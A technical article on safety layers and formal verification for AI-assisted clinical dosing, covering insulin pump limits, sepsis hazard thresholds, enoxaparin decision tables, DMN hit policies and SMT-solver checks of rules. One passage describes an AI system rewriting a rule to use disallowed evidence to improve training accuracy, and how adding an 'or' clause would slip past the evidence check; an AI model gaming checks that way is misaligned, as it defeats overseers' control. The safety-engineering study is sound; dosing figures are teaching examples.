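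Cutting a dose to the maximum is reasonable here because the system can give more later. It would be a bad way to handle the enoxaparin error, because cutting 600 mg to the absolute limit of 150 mg would turn an obvious mistake into a plausible-looking overdose. Cutting to the maximum can also hide that something went wrong. The open-source insulin system iAPS, according to its *Pump Settings* documentation, lowers an excessive basal rate to the maximum without notifying the user.

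Sarkar tested LLM-T1D on 10 simulated adults and 10 simulated adolescents, who ate 180 g of carbohydrate a day without telling the system about their meals. Sarkar compared it with conventional treatment, in which simulated patients announced their meals and made realistic mistakes in counting carbohydrates. A catastrophic failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Simulated group | Measure | Conventional treatment | Original controller | Better language model |
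|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 69.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% |
| Adults | Catastrophic failures | 0.35% | 2.79% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 70.2% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| Adolescents | Catastrophic failures | 0.00% | 4.93% | 1.48% |

The language model did better than the controller it imitated, but in adults it failed catastrophically more than four times as often as conventional treatment, which had no such failures in adolescents. Not having to announce meals is convenient, but that doesn't seem worth the added risk. Sarkar doesn't report how the system performs without the safety layer, so the results can't show how much the limits helped. A note under the results describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper, so it is unclear how many of the numbers come from new simulations.

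### When the safety layer has the wrong facts

The safety layer cuts a hallucinated dose of 50 units to the maximum of 5, but it can release a wrong dose below that maximum. The paper's claim that the layer makes the pump "impervious to isolated LLM hallucinations" is therefore too broad. Suppose a patient's glucose is steady at 140 mg/dL, they have no insulin on board, and one unit lowers their glucose by about 40 mg/dL. They need little or no extra insulin, but the model proposes 3 units. The layer releases the dose, and their glucose could fall towards 20 mg/dL. The layer would cancel further boluses once glucose was low and falling quickly, but it can't take back the first one. LLM-T1D also has a program that looks for contradictions between the model's explanation and its dose, but it may miss an error that appears in both.

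The protection is weaker still when the inputs are wrong. If the sensor reads 210 and rising while the patient's real glucose is 90 and falling, the model will propose a bolus and the layer won't cancel it, because both use the same reading. If someone enters twice the patient's real daily insulin, a maximum based on that figure will be about twice as high as it should be. If the patient injects insulin with a pen, the pump's estimate of insulin on board will be too low. Sarkar leaves tests with noisy sensors and corrupted inputs to future work and describes the work as a simulation study, not evidence that the system is ready for patients.

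### Limits in an established insulin system

Control-IQ, a commercial system that adjusts insulin automatically, has published limits that are useful for comparison. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System User Guide*, version 7.6 predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. With its normal settings, it reduces basal insulin if the prediction is 112.5 mg/dL or lower and can stop it at 70 or lower. If the prediction is 180 or higher, it can give an automatic bolus of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. According to Cambridge University Hospitals, this bolus is 60% of the calculated correction.

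The prediction lets Control-IQ act earlier than the example rule in LLM-T1D. If a patient's glucose is 125 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a straight-line forecast gives 65 mg/dL in half an hour, so Control-IQ could stop basal insulin at once. LLM-T1D's rule would not apply until glucose fell below 100 mg/dL, and it would then stop only boluses.

Control-IQ also has a cumulative limit. If the pump has delivered half of the patient's total daily insulin within two hours, and this remains true for 20 minutes, Control-IQ suspends insulin for at least five minutes. This limit depends on a daily total that someone types in, so it can be wrong. For a patient who needs 20 units a day, it should be 10 units in two hours, but if someone enters 100 by mistake, it becomes 50. The 6-unit limit on an automatic bolus doesn't change with the number entered, but 6 units is a lot for a child who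 needs only 10 a day, so the fixed limit wouldn't be enough on its own.

If the sensor loses contact for more than 20 minutes, the pump returns to the patient's programmed basal rate, up to 3 units per hour. This fallback handles missing readings well, but it would not trigger if the sensor kept sending plausible wrong numbers.

The system also applies range checks to its own settings. It accepts weights from 55 to 308 pounds and daily insulin from 10 to 100 units. These checks stop gross typing errors, but they would still accept an entry of 60 in the pounds field from an adult who weighs 60 kg. The ranges also determine who can use the system. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology* gives minimums of 20 pounds and 5 units a day for the newer Control-IQ+, and Dexcom, a sensor manufacturer, gives a maximum weight of 440 pounds. These wider ranges allow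 more people to benefit but will also let more wrong entries through.

The evidence for Control-IQ is much stronger than the evidence for LLM-T1D. In two randomised trials, 190 people used Control-IQ for four to six months, and none had severe low blood sugar. The trials tested the whole system, so they don't show what each limit contributed.

### Deriving limits from hazards

Drug labels and pharmacy protocols supply many limits, but some treatments have no agreed maximum. For these, a developer can start from the harm to be avoided and work back to a limit. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to the AI Clinician, an earlier reinforcement learning system for treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood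 pressure.

The team asked how too much or too little of each treatment could hurt a patient. They used the literature and expert opinion to settle on four hazards, and expressed each in measurements found in hospital records. Mean pressure is average arterial blood pressure, and venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, both in mm Hg. Venous pressure roughly indicates how much fluid the patient has.

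| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure driven too high | Mean pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2.5% |
| Untreated lack of fluid | Mean pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 53.8% |
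| Fluid overload | Mean pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37.4% |

The last column shows why hazard-based limits need testing against real decisions. Clinicians broke the low-pressure rule more than half the time it applied. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, but the team suggests that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data also still included some patients near the end of life. The high-pressure rule has legitimate exceptions too, such as some patients with brain injuries. If these rules had been hard limits, they would have blocked many decisions, and nobody knows how many of those were right.

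The thresholds are also open to dispute. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure and that venous pressure is a poor measure of fluid, so they repeated their comparison of the AI with clinicians at a range of blood pressure thresholds. The more recent *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that trials still favour neither generous nor restrictive early fluid treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation with unsafe AI advice, in which independent intensive care doctors validated the scenarios because sepsis treatment has no ground truth.

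Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for each unsafe decision, rather than using their thresholds to check its outputs. Unsafe decisions fell from 20,079 to 18,929 out of about 984,000, compared with 21,489 made by clinicians. The penalty only made unsafe decisions less likely, whereas a check after the model could have blocked all 18,929 that remained.

Blocking wouldn't help with two of the hazards, though. If the model recommends no fluid for a patient who badly needs it, and the layer blocks the recommendation, the patient still gets no fluid. A lower limit has to trigger an action, such as an urgent call to a doctor.

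### The guarantee of a range check

A range check guarantees that every number it releases satisfies

lower limit ≤ released number ≤ upper limit

If the code releases a dose only when it is at least 30 and at most 150, no dose outside those limits is released, whatever the model proposes, as long as the code is correct and every order goes through it. The code should test for exactly this condition and block everything else. The rule "block if the dose is above 150 or below 30" is not equivalent, because it can release the result of a failed calculation. Many programming languages represent that result with a special value, "not a number", and both comparisons with it are false, so the code does not block it.

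A number can meet the guarantee and still be wrong for the patient, because even correct limits account only for the facts they use. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues list errors that infusion pumps can't detect on their own, including the wrong drug, the wrong patient, an accidental change in the concentration of the solution and a change in the patient's condition. If the woman with the clot started bleeding this morning, 60 mg of enoxaparin once a day would still pass every limit in her table, because none of them depends on whether she is bleeding.

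## Writing the rules matrix

Unlike a range check, a rules matrix can stop an injection when the patient is bleeding, as long as bleeding is one of its conditions. Someone has to choose those conditions, usually working from a drug label or clinical guideline written for people to read.

### From sentences to conditions

Researchers worked out a method for this in the 1990s. Shiffman, Leape and Greenes (1993), in *Translation of appropriateness criteria into practice guidelines*, used decision tables to turn an expert panel's criteria for heart bypass surgery into practice guidelines. Shiffman and Greenes (1994), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines with Logic and Decision-table Techniques*, then applied such tables to a US guideline on using vaccination to stop mothers passing hepatitis B to their newborns. Their method has four steps:

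1. Name the conditions that the guideline depends on.
2. List the possible values of each condition.
3. Write out every combination of values and delete the impossible ones.
4. Turn the recommendations into rules and compare them with the combinations that remain.

A combination of conditions without a rule is a gap, and two rules with identical conditions may contradict each other. The hepatitis guideline had gaps, which a doctor can handle using common sense but a program can't.

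The Sanofi-Aventis label for enoxaparin illustrates the first two steps. It reduces the dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. It recommends no adjustment from 30 to 50 or from 50 to 80, but advises clinicians to check these patients often for bleeding. Creatinine clearance is a condition, and choosing a dose requires only two values for it, "below 30" and "30 or above". A table that also set how often nurses check for bleeding would need more values. The code should compare the unrounded number with 30, because rounding 29.6 up to 30 would give the patient the full dose.

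The table also needs an "unknown" value, which isn't in the label. The label can omit it because the reader is expected to find any missing result.

Naming the conditions can take much longer than this. *A CDE-based data structure for radiotherapeutic decision-making in breast cancer* (Dennstädt, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) turned a Swiss hospital's radiotherapy rules into questions with fixed types of answer. The 31 criteria in the rules became 46 questions, including four for tumour size, which covered three diameters and the method of measurement. When tested on six US guidelines, the questions covered 151 of 216 mentions of a criterion, or 70%. That is a decent result for questions drawn from one hospital's rules, but a table built on them could not fully apply many of those guidelines.

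### The enoxaparin matrix in full

The full example has three conditions. The indication is either treatment, meaning hospital treatment of a deep vein clot alongside warfarin, or prevention, meaning prevention of clots in a patient whom an acute illness has left largely immobile. Creatinine clearance can be below 30, 30 or above, or unknown. A contraindication, as defined in the first section, can be present, absent or unknown. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, which seven rows cover:

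| Row | Contraindication | Creatinine clearance | Indication | Action | Combinations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Any | Any | Block enoxaparin | 6 | Label, section 4 |
| 2 | Unknown | Any | Any | Ask a person about contraindications | 6 | Hospital policy |
| 3 | No | Unknown | Any | Ask a person for the missing data | 2 | Hospital policy |
| 4 | No | Below 30 | Treatment | 1 mg/kg once a day | 1 | Label, section 2.3 |
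| 5 | No | 30 or above | Treatment | 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, or 1.5 mg/kg once a day | 1 | Label, section 2.2 |
| 6 | No | Below 30 | Prevention | 30 mg once a day | 1 | Label, section 2.3 |
| 7 | No | 30 or above | Prevention | 40 mg once a day | 1 | Label, section 2.2 |

A cell marked "Any" also matches an unknown value. The 80-year-old woman matches row 4, so she gets 60 mg once a day. If she were in hospital with pneumonia and had no clot, she would match row 6 and get 30 mg.

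This teaching example is not a complete prescribing rule. It leaves out heart attacks, surgery, treatment at home and much else, and applying it to an excluded patient would be dangerous. After a knee replacement, for example, the label's usual preventive dose is 30 mg every 12 hours, but a program that filed the patient under "prevention" would give 40 mg once a day. A real table would need another indication, "other", that sends the case to a person.

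The source column shows that rows 2 and 3 don't come from the label. The hospital has to decide how to handle missing facts, and someone there has to take responsibility for the decision. *Representation of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Conventional and Augmented Decision Tables* (1997) proposed storing information such as each rule's source and the quality of its evidence in layers beneath the table. For row 4, the source entry could give version 21 of the label, dated 6 February 2026, so that a pharmacist knows which version to compare with a new one.

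### When several rows match

Each of the 18 combinations matches exactly one row, but a small edit can change that. Suppose someone shortens row 3 to "clearance unknown: ask", so that it applies whatever the contraindication. A bleeding patient with no creatinine result now matches two rows with different actions: block the drug (row 1) and ask for data (row 3).

Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for writing decision tables, has several policies for this. The definitions below follow Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy*.

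| Policy | How it works | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only one row may match | Error |
| Any | Several rows may match if they have the same action | Error |
| First | The first matching row applies | Block, while row 1 is above row 3 |
| Priority | The highest-ranked action applies | Block, if it ranks above asking |

The Unique hit policy is the default, according to Camunda's *DMN Hit Policy*. It seems the best choice for a safety table because a pharmacist can check whether row 4 is correct without reading the other rows.

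First-match tables are shorter because once rows 1 to 3 have dealt with contraindications and missing data, rows 4 to 7 don't need to mention them. But if someone moved row 4 to the top, a bleeding patient with poor kidney function would get a dose, even though the wording of every row was unchanged. A development note from Red Hat describes first-match tables as common but not good practice, because they don't give a clear overview of the decision logic.

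The priority policy suits safety rules if blocking ranks above asking a person, and asking a person ranks above any dose. However, it conflicts with another common precaution, a final row that matches every case so that unforeseen ones go to a person. Trisotech's *DMN Hit Policy Explained* notes that this row's action must rank last, because the table could never select anything ranked below it. If the row's action is "ask a person", which outranks the doses, the table never releases a dose. The designer could avoid this by giving the row a separate action, "no rule found", ranked last.

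Missing inputs cause a subtler problem, because a row can't match without its inputs and a later row may match in its place. In the short first-match version, if the software left the contraindication blank, none of the first three rows would match. Row 4 could then release a dose that row 1 would have blocked if the bleeding had been recorded then instead of an hour later. Wijngaard (2020) raised the problem with the organisation that maintains DMN, in *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, and proposed a policy that moves to the next row only when the earlier one can no longer match.

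The organisation rejected the proposal, arguing that the table gives the correct result for the data it has. That is reasonable if the program can run again when more data arrive, but nobody can take back an injection. The enoxaparin matrix avoids the problem by treating "unknown" as a value with its own rows.

### Exceptions to a safety row

The label also lists benzyl alcohol allergy as a contraindication. Only the multiple-dose vial contains benzyl alcohol, so a patient with the allergy can still have a prefilled syringe. Suppose a hospital first treats the allergy as an ordinary contraindication, so row 1 blocks enoxaparin for these patients. Pharmacists complain about the unnecessary blocks, and someone adds an exception at the top of a first-match table: "benzyl alcohol allergy and prefilled syringe: allow the usual dose".

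The exception resolves the complaint but also releases enoxaparin to a patient who has the allergy and is bleeding, because it comes before row 1 and doesn't check for bleeding. Moving it below row 1 doesn't help, because row 1 would block the drug for every patient with the allergy before the exception could apply.

It is better to change the definition of a contraindication so that the allergy counts only when the product is the vial. This removes one reason for blocking and leaves the others in place. Exceptions are generally safer when they narrow the condition in a safety row than when they override its action.

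### How the table grows

The number of combinations is the product of the number of values in each column. The contraindication column combines four facts that apply to every form of the drug, such as active major bleeding. If each fact had its own column with the values yes, no and unknown, the 18 combinations would become 2 × 3 × 3⁴ = 486. Adding columns for benzyl alcohol allergy (three values) and drug product (two values) would bring the total to 2,916.

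The number of rows grows more slowly than the number of combinations, because one row with "any" in some columns covers many combinations. *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN* treats each row as a box in a space with one dimension per column, and merges boxes to shorten the table. But merging is limited if each combination must still be covered by only one row.

Splitting the table often works better. A small table can combine the separate facts into one value, which is "yes" if any contraindication applies, "no" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. The main table then keeps its 18 combinations, and the benzyl alcohol exception stays in the small one. BRCommunity's *Simplifying and Optimizing Tabular Decision Models* describes the same structure, with lower-level tables for intermediate decisions. However, the main table no longer distinguishes a bleed from an old immune reaction.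 An error in the small table also carries over into the main one, so someone has to check them together.

Grouping values, as with the two clearance groups, also saves space, but it creates a sharp boundary. A patient with a clearance of 31 gets the same dose as one with 90 and, on the twice-daily schedule, twice the daily dose of one with 29. The label sets this boundary, so the table should follow it.

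Some cases are better left to clinicians. The label's dose for STEMI, a type of major heart attack, changes at age 75, but age alone does not change the dose for other indications. Adding an age column would multiply the table's size for the sake of one indication. A cardiac ward could write a separate table for STEMI, while a ward that rarely treats heart attacks could refer these cases to a clinician.

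### Vague terms

The label also contains instructions that are difficult to put in a table, such as checking for a bleeding disorder before treatment unless treatment is "urgently needed", and starting warfarin "when appropriate", usually within 72 hours. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives similar examples, such as offering a treatment "if clinically appropriate". It also cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67%. The clear recommendations may also have been less controversial, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

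"Frail" is a typical example of a vague term in a clinical rule. A hospital could define it by a score, such as 5 or more on the nine-point Clinical Frailty Scale. Patients with the same score would then get the same result, but somebody has to score each patient, and clinicians have to agree on the threshold. Alternatively, a clinician could decide whether the patient is frail and enter the answer as an input to the table. This keeps the clinician's judgement, though two clinicians may answer differently. The hospital shouldn't let a programmer quietly replace "frail" with "over 75", because an 80-year-old woman who walks five miles a day would then count as frail.

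Some recommendations shouldn't become rules. *Implementation of a software-based decision support tool for guideline-appropriate preoperative evaluation* concludes that programmers can't translate vague recommendations into digital rules, and that weak ones can make clearance for surgery too restrictive. That is a good reason not to make a weak recommendation a hard block, though it could still produce a note for the clinician. A better remedy is to catch vague wording before a guideline is published. *Development of computable guidelines* recommends that guideline groups include informatics specialists and draft the rules alongside the text.

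### Disagreement and patients with several diseases

Row 5 allows two regimens because the label does. Similarly, when experts disagree about two safe treatments, the table can permit both and leave the choice to the clinician. If some experts consider one of the treatments dangerous, the row should refer the case instead.

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) uses 240 rules, six per case, to score treatment decisions. Each rule lists acceptable, prohibited and fallback actions. Some actions are acceptable only under a stated condition and score zero if that condition isn't met. The framework records reasonable disagreement as a clinical boundary.

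Whole guidelines can also disagree. *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines* modelled Dutch and US cancer guidelines as decision trees, and the owners of each guideline approved its model. Putting two guidelines in the same form makes their differences easier to find, but a hospital still has to choose which one to follow.

Rules are harder to write for patients with several diseases, because two correct tables can give different doses. Suppose the woman's creatinine clearance recovers to 40 and she then has a STEMI. The twice-daily regimen for her clot is 1 mg/kg, or 60 mg, every 12 hours. The label's dose for a STEMI at her age is 0.75 mg/kg, or 45 mg, every 12 hours. The lower dose may not control the clot, and the higher one exceeds the label's dose for the STEMI, so a doctor should decide.

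The matrix can't represent this patient, because its indication column accepts only one value. If the software took the first diagnosis on her record, the order of the diagnoses would determine her dose. The matrix should have a "more than one indication" value that refers the case. Testing might not reveal the problem, because both indications lead to 60 mg once a day at her current clearance of 28.3.

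### Rules drafted by a language model

Writing rules by hand is slow, so developers may want a language model to draft them. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert UK guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules. The model extracted the medical terms, then the relationships between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text.

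Most of the rules were correct, and the model rarely invented anything. Its most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". It also missed the order of events in a recommendation to scan patients before draining the bile duct. On 20 fictional patients, about 89% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made about 77% of the recommendations it should have. Many of the errors came from extracting the patients' facts, so these percentages don't measure the rules alone.

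Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but omissions need particular attention because they can make a rule too broad. The label lists 1.5 mg/kg once a day for treating clots in hospital but not at home. If the model left out "in hospital", the rule would also cover home treatment and still look plausible. A reviewer therefore has to read each rule next to its source, as the three clinicians did.

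### Restricting the evidence a rule may use

A rule can also use the wrong kind of evidence. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, describe a check for this in AnFiSA, an open-source program that helps geneticists find DNA variants that may cause disease. AnFiSA runs a first-match list of rules and records which rule determined the outcome for each variant. In their example, a list of 21 steps reduces 5,628,753 variants to 55.

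A dictionary classifies more than 100 data fields by their purpose, area of knowledge, biological scale and method of collection. The author of a rule declares which kinds of evidence the rule should use, and the software checks the rule's fields against this declaration before the rule runs. Suppose a rule declared to use "clinical evidence" accepts variants that a database lists as disease-causing. An AI system then replaces the database with a computer prediction because that improves accuracy on the training data. The software rejects the new rule because the dictionary classifies the prediction as "bioinformatics inference".

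In symbols, if M is the set of declarations and V the set of fields in the rule, the rule passes when

for every m in M, there is at least one v in V that matches m

The weakness is that "at least one" matching field is enough. If the AI system kept the database field and added "or the prediction is positive", the rule would still pass, because the database field matches every declaration. Bouzinier and colleagues chose this version because a stricter one would reject too many legitimate rules that mix evidence. They haven't yet built a way to forbid a particular kind of evidence.

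A hospital could adapt the idea to require laboratory evidence for kidney function, but the check should cover every input to a dose calculation. Under the "at least one" test, a measured creatinine would be enough even if the patient's weight were a language model's guess.

AnFiSA's rules also show that rewriting a decision tree as a first-match list can easily change a decision. Bouzinier and colleagues make this conversion and describe the logic as the same, but the two versions aren't equivalent. The tree excludes a variant likely to disable a gene unless at least one of two tests supports it. In the list, if neither test supports the variant, it moves on to a later rule intended for a different type of variant, and that rule accepts it if its score is high enough. This may rarely happen in practice.

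The check also does not test whether a rule is clinically correct, as Bouzinier and colleagues acknowledge. Their example excludes variants with a population frequency of 1% or more in one place, but only those above 1% in another. Both versions pass because both use the right kind of evidence. In the enoxaparin matrix, writing "30 or below" instead of "below 30" would halve the daily dose of a patient on the twice-daily schedule whose clearance is exactly 30.

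## Proving properties of the matrix before use

A reviewer can easily overlook an error such as "30 or below" instead of "below 30", because the table still looks right. A more reliable method is to write down what the table must always or never do and have software check that each statement holds for every possible input.

### What to prove

Five properties suit almost any rules matrix:

1. Every input has an action. If a patient matches no row, the outcome depends on the surrounding code, which might block the dose or might treat the empty result as approval.
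2. No two rows conflict. If a patient matches two rows, both must give the same action.
3. The table never allows a forbidden action. For example, a patient with a contraindication never gets enoxaparin, and a patient with a clearance below 30 never gets it twice a day.
4. Every row can apply to someone. If no patient can trigger a row, another row is probably hiding it.
5. Making a critical input unknown never makes the action less cautious.

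The ban on forbidden actions is an invariant, and a table that blocked doses for every patient would satisfy it. The fourth property guards against this, because some rows release a dose and each of those rows must apply to at least one patient.

The last property needs a ranking of the actions by caution. With the ranking from the previous section (block, then ask a person, then any dose), the enoxaparin matrix fails this check. If the record shows that a patient is bleeding, row 1 blocks the drug, but if the record doesn't show whether she is bleeding, row 2 only asks a person. Neither row releases a dose, so the failure isn't dangerous. The hospital could make row 2 block as well, but then everyone with an incomplete record would go without the drug until someone completed it. Ranking blocking and asking equally makes more sense, and the matrix then has the property. Someone with clinical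 knowledge has to choose the ranking before software can check the property.

### How a solver proves a property

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements true together. If no such values exist, it can often prove that. To prove a property, a programmer therefore asks the solver for an input that breaks it, and the property holds if the solver proves that none exists.

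The programmer first lists the inputs and their possible values. In the enoxaparin matrix, the contraindication is yes, no or unknown, the indication is treatment or prevention, and the clearance is unknown or a number of at least zero. Each row then becomes a statement. Row 4, for instance, becomes:

if contraindication = no and clearance < 30 and indication = treatment, then action = 1 mg/kg once a day

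To check that contraindicated patients never get the drug, the programmer adds the opposite:

contraindication = yes and action ≠ block

Row 2 requires an unknown contraindication and rows 3 to 7 require none, so only row 1 can match. Its action is "block", which contradicts the second half of the added statement. No input can satisfy all the statements at once, so the property holds for every input.

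This argument does not use the patient's clearance. A solver can rule out whole groups of inputs in this way, so it can check tables that have too many combinations to try individually. It can also handle a clearance with infinitely many possible values.

If an input breaks the property, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Someone can then enter those values into the real table and check the result.

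Two of the properties need a different question. To check that a row can apply to someone, the programmer asks the solver for an input that triggers it, and the row passes if the solver finds one. To check the effect of missing information, the programmer gives the solver two copies of a patient, identical except that one critical input is unknown in the second. The solver then looks for a pair in which the second copy gets a less cautious action.

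### Two planted faults

Suppose a programmer writes "above 30" instead of "30 or above" in rows 5 and 7. When the solver searches for a patient who matches no row, it finds one with no contraindication and a clearance of exactly 30. Such patients exist. For example, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a clearance of (140 − 80) × 54 / (72 × 1.5) = 30 for an 80-year-old man who weighs 54 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL.

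Now suppose the table is correct again, applies the first rule that matches, and counts the allergy as a contraindication. A programmer adds the benzyl alcohol exception from the previous section at the top and encodes its "usual dose" for treatment patients as 1 mg/kg every 12 hours.

If the property is "a contraindicated patient never gets a dose", the solver may first return a patient who has the allergy, is getting a prefilled syringe and isn't bleeding. The exception was written for this patient, so the programmer leaves the rule alone and narrows the property to "a patient with active major bleeding never gets a dose". The solver then returns a patient with both the allergy and a bleed, which shows a real fault in the rule. A person therefore has to read each counterexample and decide whether to change the rule or the property.

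The same exception also skips the kidney rows, which violates another property. If the woman in the example had the allergy, she would get 60 mg every 12 hours, double her correct daily dose.

| Property | Patient who breaks it | What the table does |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has an action | No contraindication, clearance 30, treatment | No row matches |
| A bleeding patient never gets a dose | Bleeding, allergy, prefilled syringe, clearance 60, treatment | Allows 1 mg/kg every 12 hours |
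| Below 30, nobody gets a twice-daily dose | No bleeding, allergy, prefilled syringe, clearance 28.3, treatment | Allows 1 mg/kg every 12 hours |

Moving the exception below row 1 removes these counterexamples, but then the solver finds that no patient can trigger the exception. The narrower definition of a contraindication from the previous section passes every check.

### Why random tests can miss a fault

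The usual alternative is to run the table on many random inputs. If a fraction p of all inputs breaks a rule, the chance that n random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Twelve yes-or-no conditions make 4,096 combinations. If only one combination breaks a rule, 1,000 random tests have about a 78% chance of missing it ((4,095/4,096)¹⁰⁰⁰). Finding it with 95% probability takes about 12,300 random tests.

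Testing every combination once takes only 4,096 tests and is certain to find the fault. For a table this small, that is better than random testing and proves as much as a solver does. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used both a solver and exhaustive listing on rules for a mental-health chatbot. They proved seven theorems with the solver Z3 and separately listed all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. A solver becomes necessary when there are too many combinations to list, or when an input such as clearance can be any number.

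Random testing is also a weak baseline, because testers know to try values on and around a threshold. Three tests at 29.9, 30 and 30.1 would reveal the gap in rows 5 and 7. The faulty exception is harder to find by choosing tests carefully, because a tester would have to think of a bleeding patient who also has a rare allergy and is getting a particular product.

### CIV-Bench: solver, random tests, language models and physicians

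*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint from June, compares these methods on a benchmark called CIV-Bench. Its authors work for Waymark, which provides free medical and social care to US patients on Medicaid. The benchmark has 832 synthetic items, each with a set of clinical rules and a safety property. The rules break the property in 612 items and satisfy it in the other 220.

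Some items cover a single visit. For example, a rule set must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together, and marking a critical fact as unknown must never make a triage decision less urgent. Others follow a patient over several visits. For example, once a clinician records a patient's unmet social need, it must stay open until someone deals with it. A "stress tier" contains artificially hard items, such as one dangerous exception hidden among many irrelevant rules.

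The team found the correct answers without a solver, by listing every input or exploring every state that a course of care could reach. They then compared Z3 with 1,000 random tests per item and with two language models acting as judges, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which the team ran locally.

| Method | Faulty items found (of 612) | Faulty items called safe | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
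|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 (93.0%) | 43 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 (98.4%) | 6 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |

Z3's perfect score mainly shows that the team translated the rules correctly. The rules are finite, so a correctly programmed solver with enough time will find every fault.

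Random testing found every fault that depended on up to four conditions or visits, but only 56.5% of those that depended on six and 35.7% of those that depended on twelve. It also found every fault that depended on eight, which the preprint attributes to a different mix of items. Of the 43 faults it missed, 16 were in the stress tier and the other 27 involved several visits. It found every realistic fault within a single visit, so it would probably do well on a table like the enoxaparin matrix.

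In one of the items that random testing missed, a patient's social need disappears from the list after several visits although nobody has addressed it. This happens only after a particular sequence of events. If each visit can go four ways, one exact sequence of six visits has a 1 in 4,096 chance of occurring, as in the example above.

Z3 found the sequence by treating each visit as a step and checking whether any series of steps, up to a fixed length, leads to the fault. This check can't rule out a fault after a longer series, so the team added a proof by induction for the corrected rules. The proof shows that a series of safe steps can never lead to an unsafe one, however long the care lasts. An equivalent property for the woman with the clot might be that once the layer has blocked a dose, the alert stays open until a clinician responds.

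Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the items, 20 of them faulty. By majority vote they found 16 of the 20 faults and raised one false alarm. They found every fault that depended on up to three conditions, three of the four that depended on four, and one of the four that depended on six. On the same items, Z3 and the language-model judge found all 20 faults, and random testing found 18. With so few items, the physicians' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Physicians also don't normally read formal rules. Still, it would be unwise to rely on clinicians reading a table to find faults that depend on many conditions at once.

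### Real guidelines and a fault in the verifier

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* also tests parts of three published guidelines. For each, the team proved that a faithful version of the rules was safe, then introduced a realistic copying error and used the solver to search for a patient who would be harmed.

The first guideline covers babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. It requires hospital admission for every baby aged 21 days or younger, and no baby should go home with a high-risk blood marker, a temperature above 38.5°C or an abnormal urine test. In the faulty version, the team left out one marker, a count of more than 4,000 neutrophils (white blood cells that fight infection) per cubic millimetre. The solver found a case in which these rules would send home a 22-day-old, just too old for the age rule, with a high neutrophil count and otherwise normal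 markers.

The second guideline requires urgent treatment for very high blood pressure in pregnancy, meaning systolic of at least 160 or diastolic of at least 110. Replacing "or" with "and" left patients untreated if only one reading was high. The third forbids the clot-dissolving drug alteplase for a stroke patient whose blood pressure is 185/110 or higher. When the team left out the diastolic limit, the solver found a patient who would get the drug despite a dangerous diastolic pressure.

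These errors are believable, but the team planted them and already had a correct property to test against. If the same person had forgotten the neutrophil count in both the rules and the property, the proof would have succeeded. It is therefore safer for different people to write the rules and the properties, each working from the original guideline.

The proof for the babies covered 1,696 combinations, which is 53 ages times the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no findings. The rules therefore apparently received "neutrophils above 4,000" as a yes or no. If the code that compared the count with the threshold used 40,000 by mistake, the proof would still succeed.

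During the evaluation, the team also found a fault in their own verifier. For a while, when the solver ran out of time and returned "unknown", the verifier reported that the rules were proved safe. A programmer can make this mistake by writing "if there is no counterexample, report safe". The code should report a property as proved only if the solver explicitly confirms that no counterexample exists. The team noticed the fault because they already had the right answers. A hospital could test its own verifier the same way, by giving it tables with planted faults and checking that it finds them.

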